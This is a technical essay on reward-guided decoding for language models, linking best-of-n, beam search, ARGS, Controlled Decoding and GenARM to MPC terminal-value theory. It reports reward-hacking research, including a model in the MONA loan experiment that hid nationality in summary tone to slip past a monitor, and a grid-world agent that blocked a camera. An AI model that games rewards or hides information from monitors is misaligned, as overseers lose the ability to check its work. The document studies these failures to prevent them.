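The clearest early examples of strange text come from mathematics. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) searched over solution steps with PaLM 2, a Google model. A process reward model estimated how likely the base model was to reach a correct answer from each step. Some searches ended in repetitive steps that added no information, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long. A wrong score for unfinished text would produce the same two problems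 in the "Certainly" example and its mirror image, though the examples alone don't establish the cause.

Snell and colleagues also compared beam search with a form of best-of-n sampling that used the same reward model. Beam search did better with a small budget, but its advantage shrank as the budget grew, and it often fell behind. The pattern depended on difficulty:

- On the easiest two-fifths of the questions, beam search got worse as the budget increased from 4 to 256 generated solutions, while best-of-n did not.
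- On the next two-fifths, beam search was consistently better.
- On the hardest fifth, no method made much progress.

Both methods used the same scorer to choose a final answer, so the loss on easy questions must come from the choices among unfinished solutions. On harder questions, the base model rarely finds a correct solution unaided, and even imperfect guidance on unfinished solutions helps.

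Snell and colleagues tested a longer lookahead, letting the base model write one or three further steps before scoring each candidate. This generally did worse than the other search methods for the same budget. They describe it as the most powerful search and so the most prone to exploit the scorer. But they also counted the extra steps as part of the budget, which left fewer candidates, and that could explain the result too. With three further steps, a budget of 256 allows only 64 candidates.

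Snell and colleagues' first process reward model had failed even earlier. It was trained on a public dataset of GPT-4 solutions, and best-of-n sampling with PaLM 2 was enough to exploit it. They suspected that PaLM 2's solutions differed too much from the training data, and they replaced the model with one trained on PaLM 2's own continuations.

Other results favour judging complete text. When Chittepu and colleagues combined a helpfulness reward with a penalty for harmful content, best-of-n sampling balanced the two better than the other inference-time methods they tested, including token-by-token steering. However, *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes from a theoretical analysis that beam search has a fundamental advantage over best-of-n, because it abandons weak prefixes early and uses the saved computation on promising ones. The two positions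 are compatible, since early pruning can save computation without discarding good text only when the scores of prefixes are informative.

### Reward hacking with complete responses

Waiting for complete responses exposes the decoder to errors in the final reward instead. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) defines hacking as the point at which stronger selection still raises the reward model's score and the divergence from the base model but lowers the true reward. The paper compares hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the item most.

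A small example shows the pattern. Replace each score by its percentile u among the base model's responses, so that u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The best of n responses then has the density n · u^(n−1). Suppose that the true reward equals u up to the 90th percentile and is zero above it, because the top tenth of the scores belongs to worthless text. The average true reward is then n/(n + 1) · 0.9^(n+1):

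| Responses n | Average percentile of the selected response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.405 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.492 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.285 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.005 |

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and similar methods, the true reward can change direction at most once as selection gets stronger. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but the true reward need not rise and then fall. It may also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise.

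When the true reward has a single peak, the best setting is easy to find. The HedgeTune algorithm takes a sample of responses with both the reward model's score and the true reward, and solves for the setting at which the true reward stops rising. It can tune n, the number of responses in best-of-n, or λ in soft best-of-n, which draws one of the n responses with probability proportional to exp(λ · score). At the best λ, score and true reward are uncorrelated among the responses that the method selects. The correlation is positive at lower λ and negative at higher λ.

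In a test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made true reward fall as the score rose among the top 5% of scores. With about 50 or more responses, tuned soft best-of-n earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, with a quarter of the labels wrong in some runs. Hacking appeared in some of these runs, and tuning λ kept the true reward at its peak. The "true" reward in this second experiment was the larger model's score, so the results show agreement with that model and not with people.

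HedgeTune needs samples of the true reward, which can be expensive when people have to judge the outputs. Short-horizon exploitation is easier to measure, because the decoder can finish the text and compare the score W with the finished text's reward. A developer can therefore choose w by measuring that reward on a set of test prompts, although the single-peak theorem doesn't cover a decoder that selects again at every token.

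Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, calculate how much an imperfect reward model can harm best-of-N. If the model's mean squared error is ε² on responses from the base model, it can reach N · ε² on selected responses, because best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as before. Their bound on the shortfall from a good alternative policy is the sum of two parts. The first shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, while the second, √N · ε, grows with N. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.02, the second part is 0.2 for N = 100 and reaches 1, the whole range, for N = 2,500 (ignoring constant factors). They also construct problems in which the shortfall grows in proportion to √N · ε, apart from logarithmic factors.

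Their remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty, which charges much more for making rare responses common. The ideal distribution multiplies each response's base probability by

max{ 0, ( r(x, y) − λ ) / β },

where β is now the weight of the chi-squared penalty and λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The algorithm draws N responses to estimate λ. It then goes through a set of samples, accepts each with a probability proportional to this factor, and returns the first accepted response.

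Under the chi-squared penalty, the factor multiplying a response's probability grows linearly with reward, whereas in q\* it grows exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the chi-squared factor is at most 11, while the KL factor can be as much as 22,000 for a rare response. An error in the score of such a response therefore does far less damage under the chi-squared penalty, and for any fixed β the guaranteed performance doesn't fall as N increases. But Huang and colleagues point out that the exact KL-regularised distribution can fall short of the best achievable guarantee for every choice of β, so even a decoder that reproduced q\* perfectly would be vulnerable to errors in the score.

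They tested both methods with up to 8,192 responses per question. The table gives the change in accuracy relative to the base model, Phi-3-Mini, on GSM8K:

| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-N | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

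Pessimism prevented the loss with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the better ones. Huang and colleagues tuned β for each case, which favours their method, and many of the differences across their tasks were not statistically significant. Choosing a better reward model mattered more than changing the selection rule. Neither rule can separate wrong high scores from correct ones, and pessimism only limits how much probability any high-scoring response can gain.

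### When a short horizon protects

Some exploits take several steps, and a short horizon can remove the incentive to start them. Farquhar and colleagues' training method, MONA, relies on this. An overseer supplies MONA's approval reward by judging how useful an action will be later, without observing its consequences.

In a second experiment, a language model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan based on the rewritten text. By construction, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

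Ordinary reinforcement learning produced a model that rarely triggered the monitor but still scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to hide the information in the tone of the summary. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the experimenters changed only the nationality on the application, the model's performance dropped sharply. With MONA, the model matched the best score possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its performance.

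The third experiment varied the horizon length. In a small grid world, an agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in. Farquhar and colleagues used the value of a well-behaved strategy as the approval reward. The agent pushed in one box as intended when the horizon was one step, but learned to block the camera when the horizon was long. When they added noise to the approval reward, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, it performed well without the exploit at some intermediate horizon.

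Farquhar and colleagues also give a multi-step version, which sums the immediate rewards within the horizon and adds the approval reward at its end. This has the form of the MPC objective, with approval as the terminal value W. On this reading, the grid-world result means that a longer lookahead makes up for errors in W but also gives the planner more room to exploit the reward.

MONA does not protect W itself. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to influence later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval it receives now. An action that only looks useful to the overseer earns the same approval as one that is useful. This is short-horizon exploitation again, this time in training. The method replaces multi-step exploits with one-step exploits, assuming that an overseer can detect one-step exploits more easily. It also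 gives up good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, and Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025.

The source of the approval was critical. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model completed each episode, and the result served as the approval reward. The hidden signals came back because the frozen model also responded to the tone of the summary. For a text decoder, completing the text is the most direct way to correct a misleading W, since W is supposed to predict the final reward and checking it against actual completions makes it more accurate. The same procedure brings the exploit back in MONA because it ties the approval to a final reward that the agent can manipulate, when the approval is supposed to be independent of that reward.

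Short-horizon exploitation should therefore be the larger problem whenever W is only an estimate of the final reward, because a short lookahead is then exposed to every flaw in the final reward as well as the errors in the estimate. This applies to ARGS and to any decoder whose final reward is an exact check, such as a strict JSON parser. In these cases, scoring finished text is safer, as long as the decoder doesn't select so strongly that errors in the final reward decide which text it picks.

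The protective effect should dominate when early steps can corrupt the final reward and W comes from a separate judgement that is reliable for single steps. This is the case for an agent that writes its own tests, but usually not for an ordinary chat response, because one fixed reward model supplies both scores. Even in a chat response, an early sentence such as "Experts have verified the following answer" might raise the score of everything after it, and a longer lookahead would be more likely to find that combination.

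A developer can tell which problem a decoder has by recording three numbers for each response in a sample: W partway through, the reward of the finished text, and an independent judgement of its quality. If W is high and the finished reward is low, the decoder is exploiting the score of unfinished text. If more search raises the finished reward while the independent judgement gets worse, the problem is the final reward, and a more accurate W would only help the decoder exploit it.

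## Terminal values that restore a guarantee

A decoder with a short lookahead can still have a guarantee if its terminal value W satisfies one inequality at every unfinished prefix. This inequality is premise 3 of the terminal-cost theorem, restated for text generation. Some terminal values satisfy it exactly, at least in theory, but the raw reward-model score that ARGS uses generally doesn't.

### A condition on the next token

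The inequality also appears in research on rollout, a method for improving an existing procedure, called the base heuristic. Rollout tries each possible next step, completes the solution from there with the base heuristic, and takes the step with the best final result. Bertsekas (2020), in *Constrained Multiagent Rollout and Multidimensional Assignment with the Auction Algorithm*, proves that rollout does at least as well as its base heuristic under a sequential improvement condition. This condition requires that, from every partial solution, the best trial completion be at least as good as continuing with the heuristic. When the condition fails, rollout can do worse than the heuristic alone.

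This setting is close to text generation, because the state can be the whole sequence of steps so far and the cost can be zero until the end. *Data-driven Rollout for Deterministic Optimal Control* (Li, Johansson and colleagues, 2021) proves the result for a lookahead of any length and notes that stability proofs in MPC use a related condition.

For text, write sv for the prefix s followed by the token v, and let W equal the reward model's score on finished text. Without a charge for leaving the base model's distribution, the condition is

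W(s) ≤ max_v W(sv) for every unfinished prefix s.

Under this condition, a decoder that searches all N-token plans ends with a reward of at least W(prompt). Let W_N(s) be the highest terminal value that any N-token plan from s can reach, where a plan stops early if the text ends. The proof follows the MPC proof line by line:

| Step | MPC | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Execute | The first action leads to the predicted state x_1 | The first token leads to the predicted prefix s_1 |
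| Shift | The remaining N − 1 actions still lead to x_N | The remaining N − 1 tokens still lead to the planned prefix z, with W(z) = W_N(s) |
| Append | Premise 3 supplies an action whose stage cost the fall in terminal cost covers | The condition supplies a token v with W(zv) ≥ W(z), unless z is already finished |
| Compare | The new plan costs at most V_N(x) − ℓ(x, u_0) | The new plan reaches a value of at least W_N(s) |
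| Replan | The best plan from x_1 costs no more than this one | The best plan from s_1 is at least as good, so W_N(s_1) ≥ W_N(s) |
| Conclude | The cost keeps falling, and the system converges to the target | A length limit ends the text, and the final reward is at least W_N(prompt) |

Applying the condition N times from the prompt shows that W_N(prompt) is at least W(prompt), which completes the proof. It also shows that a longer exact lookahead can raise the guaranteed minimum but cannot lower it.

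A terminal value W that gives every unfinished prefix the lowest possible reward satisfies the condition, but the theorem then guarantees only that reward. To be useful, W must also be high at the prompt, ideally at least as high as the base model's average reward.

The average reward of any fixed procedure for finishing the text meets the condition, because an average over next tokens can't exceed the value of the best one. The guaranteed minimum is then the procedure's average reward. The procedure can be the base model, another language model or a human writer.

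### The same result with a KL penalty

A decoder that samples its tokens and pays for divergence from the base model needs a stronger condition:

W(s) ≤ β · log E_ref[ exp( W(sv)/β ) ],

where E_ref averages over next tokens v drawn from the base model. The right-hand side is the most that any next-token distribution can achieve on expected W minus β times its divergence from the base model. This is therefore the sequential improvement condition again, with a distribution as the action and the KL penalty as the stage cost.

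Suppose the decoder samples each token in proportion to π_ref(v | s) · exp(W(sv)/β). The proof takes four steps.

1. Let c(s) = E_ref[ exp(W(sv)/β) ], the constant that normalises these probabilities. Then p(v | s) = π_ref(v | s) · exp(W(sv)/β) / c(s).
2. Taking logarithms gives W(sv) − β log( p(v | s)/π_ref(v | s) ) = β log c(s) for every token v.
3. Averaging over p turns the left-hand side into the expected next W minus β times the token's KL divergence. By the condition, this is at least W(s).
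4. Adding up the inequality over the whole response cancels the intermediate values of W. The last W is the final reward, and the per-token divergences sum to the divergence of the whole response.

The result is

expected reward − β · KL ≥ W(prompt).

The left-hand side exceeds W(prompt) by exactly the expected sum of the gaps β log c(s) − W(s) along the response, and the guarantee holds only on average.

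Three terminal values show what the two conditions demand.

- The mean value, the expected final reward if the base model finishes the text, satisfies both. It equals its own average over next tokens, and Jensen's inequality states that the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average.
- The soft value, β log E_ref[exp(r/β)] over completions, satisfies the KL condition with equality at every prefix, because averaging over the next token and then over the rest is the same as averaging over all completions at once.
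- The best-case value, the highest reward that any completion can reach, satisfies the first condition with equality, since some next token always leads toward the best completion. It fails the KL condition unless every next token has the same best-case value.

The soft value is at least the mean value and at most the best-case value. It approaches the mean value as β grows and the best-case value as β shrinks to zero.

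### Why improvement is not optimality

Suppose the base model is equally likely to write prefix A or prefix B, and β = 0.2. Under the base model, A ends with reward 1 or 0 with equal probability, and B always ends with reward 0.6. The decoder keeps steering after either prefix, so from A it reaches the ending with reward 1 in 99.3% of cases.

| Terminal value | W(A) | W(B) | W(prompt) | Chance of A | Expected reward | KL | Reward − β · KL |
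|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | – | – | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.550 |
| Mean value | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.693 |
| Soft value | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.772 |
| Best-case value | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.766 |

The mean value ranks A and B in the wrong order. It gives A a value of 0.5, as if the base model would finish the text alone, but the decoder will steer the ending too. The soft value accounts for that later steering.

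Both results are consistent with the theorem. With the mean value, the decoder reaches 0.693, above the guaranteed 0.55 but below the best possible 0.772. The theorem compares the decoder with W(prompt), not with the optimum. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) shows that the shortfall is exactly β times the KL divergence of the decoder's distribution from q\*, which here is 0.2 × 0.39, or about 0.079.

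Repeating the construction once would close the gap in this example. If W is the score that the mean-value decoder achieves from each prefix, minus its KL penalty, then W(A) rises to 0.86 and the new decoder matches q\*. Li and Bertsekas point out that repeated rollout eventually finds the optimum in their setting, where the aim is to find the most probable sequence. The computation multiplies with each round because the previous decoder has to complete every candidate.

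The best-case value does well here, although it has no guarantee, because good endings are common after A. If only one in a million completions of A had reward 1 and the rest had 0, the best-case value of A would still be 1. The sampling decoder would choose A 88% of the time but almost never reach the good ending, so its expected reward would be about 0.07, compared with 0.30 for the base model. A decoder that searched every token without a KL penalty would find that ending.

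### What a top-k cut removes

ARGS considers only the k most probable tokens, which can break either condition. Suppose two tokens each have probability 0.45 and lead to prefixes with a mean value of 0.5, while a third has probability 0.10 and leads to a prefix with a mean value of 1. The current prefix then has a mean value of 0.55, but with k = 2 the best remaining candidate has only 0.5. The KL condition also fails, because with β = 0.2 its right-hand side drops from 0.65 to 0.48.

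Treating the truncated model as the base model and computing W from its completions restores the condition, because the mean value before the choice is then 0.5. The decoder then improves on the truncated model's average, which may be lower than the full model's, and the KL penalty measures divergence from the truncated model.

### Scores learned from preferences

Training does not constrain a reward model's scores on unfinished text, so the raw score isn't guaranteed to satisfy the condition. The museum decoder already scores the candidates at each step, so it could detect the drop in score after "Happy to", but only after it has chosen those words.

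Rashid and colleagues train a reward model on partial text instead. They take pairs of responses in which people preferred one, cut both to the first i tokens, and apply the usual preference loss to the two prefixes as if the same preference held. People might not agree with that label for a given pair of prefixes. But with enough data and a flexible enough model, the difference between the two prefixes' scores gives the probability that people would prefer a response starting with the first prefix to one starting with the second.

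This makes the scores meaningful, but it does not make them a soft value. Let q_i be the distribution over i-token texts that is proportional to π_ref(s) · exp(r(s)/β). This is the optimum of the KL-regularised objective if every text stops after i tokens. Rashid and colleagues prove that their decoder samples the next token in proportion to

q_i(sv) / q_{i−1}(s).

The numerator and denominator come from different optimisation problems, one for each length. The ratios would combine into a single distribution over complete responses if q_{i−1} were always the distribution of the first i − 1 tokens of texts drawn from q_i. That requires the scores to satisfy the KL condition with equality, up to a constant for each length, which ordinary preference training does not enforce. Rashid and colleagues accept the mismatch to keep decoding fast, and argue that none of these optima is inherently better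 than the others.

The missing constants also affect the guarantee. The loss compares only prefixes of equal length, so adding 5 to the score of every 20-token prefix would change neither the loss nor the choice between next tokens. But the condition compares prefixes of different lengths, and W(prompt) could be any number. Adding a sufficiently low constant at each length makes any bounded score satisfy the condition, though the guaranteed minimum may then be far below the base model's average.

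In the example with prefixes A and B, if the preference labels follow the logistic model, this training would give A a score about 0.09 below B's. A's mean value is 0.10 below B's. Neither comparison includes the decoder's ability to steer A toward its good ending.

### Controlled Decoding and the mean value

Controlled Decoding sets W to a learned mean value. Mudgal and colleagues define the objective for each token as the expected rise in mean value minus β times the divergence of the next-token distribution. They prove that the sampling rule in the KL proof is the unique optimum of this objective, which they describe as more restrictive than the usual one for whole responses. If the mean value is exact, the decoder's regularised score is at least the base model's average reward, by the Jensen argument.

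They train the value model with either of two squared-error losses:

- CD-FUDGE lets the base model write a complete response and trains W on every prefix to predict that response's reward r. The loss at each prefix is proportional to (W(s) − r)². The best prediction under squared error is the average, so W approaches the mean value. Individual targets are noisy, because a good opening can have a bad ending by chance.
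- CD-Q replaces the target for an unfinished prefix with Σ_v π_ref(v | s) · W(sv), the average of the value model's own predictions one token later. For finished text the target is the actual reward. The training text can come from any source, but errors at later prefixes enter the targets for earlier ones.

In one experiment the reward was the length of the response, so the reward itself had no noise. The CD-FUDGE model's predictions were much noisier than the CD-Q model's.

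Mudgal and colleagues also used both value models to rank complete responses from a dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. On finished text W should equal the reward, so the value models should have matched the reward model they learned from. The reward model agreed with human labels on 70.9% of the test pairs, but CD-FUDGE agreed on 62.9% and CD-Q on 63.1%, so their values on finished text did not equal the reward in practice. A decoder can correct this with little extra compute by scoring complete candidates with the reward model itself, but the errors on unfinished text remain.

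Steering token by token with these value models barely improved helpfulness and harmlessness over the baselines. Selecting among sampled blocks improved them substantially, and best-of-n sampling did even better.

The mean value is more practical than the soft value for combining rewards. The mean value of a sum of rewards is the sum of their mean values, so a developer can add two separately trained value models with any weights, which doesn't work with soft values. Mudgal and colleagues added value models this way to offset the extra length that came with more helpful answers, though helpfulness and harmlessness fell somewhat.

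Their value model also kept working with a different base model. The theory only partly explains this. An exact mean value for the old model still meets the condition for a decoder that searches all tokens, so that decoder is guaranteed at least the old model's average reward. But the KL condition can fail, because the new model may rarely generate the tokens that average depends on. Deng and Raffel's reward-augmented decoding has the same limitation, since its value model was trained on responses in a preference dataset rather than the base model's own text.

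Rashid and colleagues compared several of these methods, measuring the average reward with a separate model that scores complete text:

| Method | Reddit summaries | Assistant dialogue | General instructions (UltraFeedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, top-k sampling | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding (CD-FUDGE) | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| Reward model trained on partial text | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
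| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |

Each average covers 100 responses, with standard errors of up to 0.33. Training on partial text clearly helped with summaries, but on dialogue its lead over ARGS could be noise. Controlled Decoding did worse than ARGS on summaries, even though the exact mean value, unlike the raw score, carries a guarantee. We can infer little from that guarantee about a learned approximation without measuring the approximation's errors.

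Best-of-10 sampling scored far higher on dialogue and general instructions. It selects complete texts by their score, and the evaluation measured that same score.

### The soft value and its approximations

The exact soft value would reproduce q\*, but computing it means averaging over every possible completion. Rohatgi and colleagues describe a common substitute, a model trained by regression to predict exp(r/β) from each prefix, using completions sampled from the base model.

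That target is harder to learn than the reward itself, because rare completions can dominate the average. Suppose one in a thousand completions has reward 1 and the rest have 0. With β = 0.1, the soft value is 0.31 while the mean value is 0.001. A sample of 100 completions contains no reward-1 completion 90% of the time, which makes the estimated soft value zero. A larger β makes the estimate more reliable but keeps the target distribution closer to the base model.

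Twist functions are another way to learn this value. Rashid and colleagues describe a method by Zhao and colleagues that learns one function ψ_i for each length i and samples tokens in proportion to π_ref(v | s) · exp(ψ_i(sv)). Training aims to match the distribution over i-token prefixes to the distribution of the first i tokens in text drawn from q\*. If the match is exact, ψ_i is the soft value divided by β, plus a constant for each length. Each prefix distribution is then the marginal of the next, which isn't true of the distributions from the partial-text reward model.

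### GenARM: one reward per token

*GenARM* avoids a separate value for unfinished text by giving each token its own reward. It trains a second language model, π_r, and defines the reward of a response as β_r · log π_r(y | x), where β_r is a scale factor. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token receives a share. Training uses the ordinary preference loss on complete responses. The decoder then samples the next token in proportion to

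π_ref(v | s) · π_r(v | s)^(1/β).

The paper proves that, with a suitable π_r, this form of reward can match any reward function up to a constant that depends only on the prompt, and so leads to the same q\*. The theorem concerns the distribution over complete responses, but the decoder normalises its probabilities separately at each token, which generally produces a different distribution.

The example with A and B shows how large the difference can be. Let π_r be a perfectly trained model with β_r = 0.2, which makes the probability of each response proportional to exp(r/0.2), and set the exponent 1/β to 1, as in the paper's main dialogue experiment. Now suppose B has ten equally likely endings that differ only in wording, all with reward 0.6. The model π_r adds up the weights of the endings after each prefix:

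- A has two endings, with weights 148.4 and 1, for a total of 149.4.
- B has ten endings with a weight of 20.1 each, for a total of 200.9.

The decoder picks A with probability 0.43, although q\* still picks it with probability 0.79. The soft value averages over endings, weighted by their probability under the base model, so splitting one ending into ten paraphrases does not change it. GenARM's rule gives each paraphrase full weight. As the number of paraphrases grows, the probability of picking A falls to zero and the regularised score approaches 0.46, below the base model's 0.55, so even perfect training does not guarantee an improvement.

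A different π_r would make the token rule exact, with next-token probabilities proportional to exp(soft value/β_r) when the exponent is 1. But its token log-probabilities would not generally sum to the original reward, so training with the preference loss would not produce this π_r.

GenARM did well in experiments despite this gap. GPT-4 judged responses to 300 dialogue prompts, preferring GenARM to ARGS in 65% of comparisons and ARGS in 26%. Against a model fine-tuned on the same preferences, GenARM won 48% of comparisons and lost 45%. A 7-billion-parameter reward model also steered a 70-billion-parameter base model, recovering more than 70% of the improvement from fine-tuning the larger model.

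### Full rollouts

A decoder can avoid a learned value by finishing each candidate text and scoring the result. The simplest version completes every candidate with greedy decoding, which always takes the base model's most probable next token, and sets W to the reward of that completion.

This W satisfies the first condition exactly. If v is the most probable token after s, the greedy completion of sv matches the greedy completion of s, so W(sv) = W(s). Bertsekas calls such a base heuristic sequentially consistent. The condition still holds under a top-k cut, because the most probable token is always among the top k. The final response therefore gets at least as high a reward as ordinary greedy decoding, regardless of how the reward model scores unfinished text.

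Li and Bertsekas prove the corresponding result for sequence probability, including when the lookahead is several tokens long. For a 200-token response with ten candidates per token, full rollouts require about 199,000 extra tokens.

Shorter rollouts need less computation but lose the guarantee. The *GenARM* paper tested Transfer-Q, a method that completes ten candidates for each token, and limited each completion to 20 tokens, so the reward model still scored unfinished text in most cases. Transfer-Q took 131 seconds to write 128 tokens, compared with 7 seconds for GenARM. GPT-4 preferred GenARM's responses in 66% of comparisons and Transfer-Q's in 28%.

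Random rollouts can also estimate the soft value during generation. *ETS* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) samples M continuations from the base model, completes each one K times, and averages exp(r/β) over each continuation's completions. It then draws one continuation with probability proportional to this average and repeats the process from there. A smaller model can generate the completions using less compute, with weights that correct for the difference between the two models. The output distribution converges to q\* as M grows and the estimates become exact, but any finite number of completions leaves some error.

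### Keeping the best completion

A decoder that samples random completions can lose a good one, which doesn't happen with greedy completions. It may find an excellent completion, write its first token, and then draw only worse completions at the next step. The excellent completion is still reachable, but the decoder hasn't saved the rest of it.

Control engineers faced the same problem with optimisers that don't reliably find the best plan. *Suboptimal model predictive control (feasibility implies stability)* (Scokaert, Mayne and Rawlings, 1999) gives conditions under which controllers that use such optimisers still stabilise a system. *Conditions under which suboptimal nonlinear MPC is inherently robust* (Pannocchia, Rawlings and Wright, 2011) uses the shifted plan with one appended action as a fallback, and allows any search method that finds a plan at least as good as this fallback. It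 also sets a requirement close to the target, which has no role in text. *Suboptimal nonlinear model predictive control with input move-blocking* (Makarow, Rösmann and Bertram, 2021) describes a simple implementation, in which a buffer holds the fallback in case the optimiser finds nothing better.

Bertsekas's fortified rollout applies the idea to discrete problems. For text, it closely resembles the redrafting method with a shrinking horizon. The decoder stores a complete draft. Before writing each token, it samples candidates for that token, completes the text from each one, and keeps the highest-scoring complete text found so far. It then writes the next token of that text.

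As with redrafting, the final response can't score below the first draft. This is true even if the sampled completions don't meet the sequential improvement condition, and however few candidates the decoder samples, because the decoder can always take the next token from the stored text, which preserves the value.

An extreme case shows how much the memory can matter. Suppose a response has ten blocks, only the last determines whether it passes a test, and each random completion passes with probability 10%. The decoder samples four completions before writing each block. Without memory, only the final four samples count, and the response passes 34% of the time. With memory, any of the 40 samples can supply the passing text, and the rate rises to 98.5%. Best-of-40 sampling would do as well but would have to write all 40 responses in full.

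Li, Johansson and colleagues use a controller that records the cost from each state on earlier successful runs and requires every new plan to end in one of those states. A robot can leave an old path and rejoin it later, so each recorded run can help with many new plans. Text prefixes form a tree, so a plan for text can end on a stored draft only if it follows that draft from the start. Old drafts therefore provide far fewer new options.

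Fortified rollout doesn't need numerical rewards. Bertsekas notes that an expert who can compare any two complete solutions is enough, as long as the comparisons are transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A person or a judge model could therefore choose between drafts. The final response would then be guaranteed to rank at least as high as the first draft in that judge's ordering. This guarantee would not limit divergence from the base model, because repeatedly keeping the top-ranked draft is still strong selection, and a judge with a consistent bias would pass that bias on to the text.

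## How value errors grow, and how far to look or commit

A learned terminal value W is approximate, so it usually violates the sequential improvement condition at some prefixes. The amount of lost reward depends on how large the errors are and how many decisions rely on them. Looking further ahead barely reduces the number of decisions, while committing to more text at a time reduces it a lot but requires the decoder to search over whole blocks of text.

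### The loss per decision

Let B(s) be the best-case value of prefix s. Suppose W(s) is within ε of B(s) at every unfinished prefix and equals the reward on finished text. Assume also that there is no KL penalty and that the response has exactly T tokens. The decoder finds the N-token plan with the highest W, writes the plan's first m tokens, and plans again.

Before the end of the text comes into view, each decision works as follows:

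1. Some N-token plan leads to a prefix z\* that still allows the best completion, so B(z\*) = B(s) and W(z\*) ≥ B(s) − ε.
2. The decoder picks a plan that ends at some z with W(z) ≥ W(z\*).
3. W overstates the value of z by at most ε, so B(z) ≥ W(z) − ε ≥ B(s) − 2ε.
4. After the first m tokens of this plan, z is still reachable, so the best-case value is still at least B(z).

Each decision therefore lowers the best achievable reward by at most 2ε. Once the end is within N tokens, the decoder sees actual rewards and loses nothing more. Before that it makes (T − N)/m decisions, rounded up, so the total loss is at most 2ε(T − N)/m with the same rounding. For T = 500:

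| Lookahead N | Commitment m | Decisions that rely on W | Largest possible loss | With ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 499 | 998ε | 9.98 |
| 20 | 1 | 480 | 960ε | 9.60 |
| 20 | 20 | 24 | 48ε | 0.48 |

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no decoder can lose more than 1, so with ε = 0.01 the bounds for m = 1 are too large to rule out any possible loss. The losses can't cancel, because the best-case value never rises as the text grows.

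A decoder that keeps delaying its answer can come very close to the 960ε bound. Suppose that each filler word at the start of a response lowers the best achievable reward by slightly less than 2ε, because it leaves less room for the answer. Suppose also that W is ε too low for prefixes with exactly 20 words of answer and ε too high for those with exactly 19. The plan "one filler word, then 19 words of answer" then scores slightly higher than "20 words of answer". With N = 20 and m = 1, the decoder writes the filler word, plans again and gets the same result, so it starts the answer only when 20 tokens remain. With m = 20, it would have written one filler word and then started the answer.

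*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a similar failure on a mathematics problem. Beam search, guided only by the correctness of each step, chose only correct steps but kept expanding a recurrence and never reached the argument that solves the problem.

The loss doesn't grow with length if W also satisfies the sequential improvement condition exactly, because the guaranteed minimum, W(prompt), is then at least B(prompt) − ε. The growth comes from inconsistency in W between neighbouring prefixes, since a W accurate to within ε can still fall by up to 2ε at every step.

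### What a discount factor hides

Reinforcement learning usually discounts future rewards, so a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, with γ below 1. Most published bounds on lookahead assume this discounting. *Plan Online, Learn Offline* (2018), which controls simulated robots by MPC with a learned terminal value, quotes a bound of 2γε/(1 − γ) for one-step lookahead and proves a bound of 2γ^N ε/(1 − γ^N) for N steps. In both, ε is the largest error in the terminal value.

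The two bounds are not directly comparable because they apply to controllers that commit to different numbers of actions before replanning. The paper describes a controller that executes only the first action of each plan, but the proof assumes that the N steps the controller takes score at least as well under the approximate terminal value as the optimal N steps do. This assumption holds if the controller carries out the whole plan (m = N), but it can fail if the controller replans after every action.

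An observation in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* gives a bound for m = 1. N-step lookahead is the same as one-step lookahead with a better terminal value, namely the one obtained by planning the other N − 1 steps. The error of that terminal value is at most γ^(N−1) ε, and putting this into the one-step bound gives 2γ^N ε/(1 − γ). For γ = 0.99:

| Lookahead N | Commitment m | Bound | Value |
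|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2γε/(1 − γ) | 198ε |
| 20 | 1 | 2γ^N ε/(1 − γ) | 164ε |
| 20 | 20 | 2γ^N ε/(1 − γ^N) | 9ε |

The smallest bound fails for m = 1, as an example of procrastination shows. Suppose a controller can start a job now or wait, and starting now gives a reward of just under 200ε right after the 20-step window. Waiting one step then lowers the value at the end of the window by just under 2ε, which errors in the terminal value can hide. The controller plans to wait one step and then start, so if it replans every step, it waits forever and loses almost 164ε.

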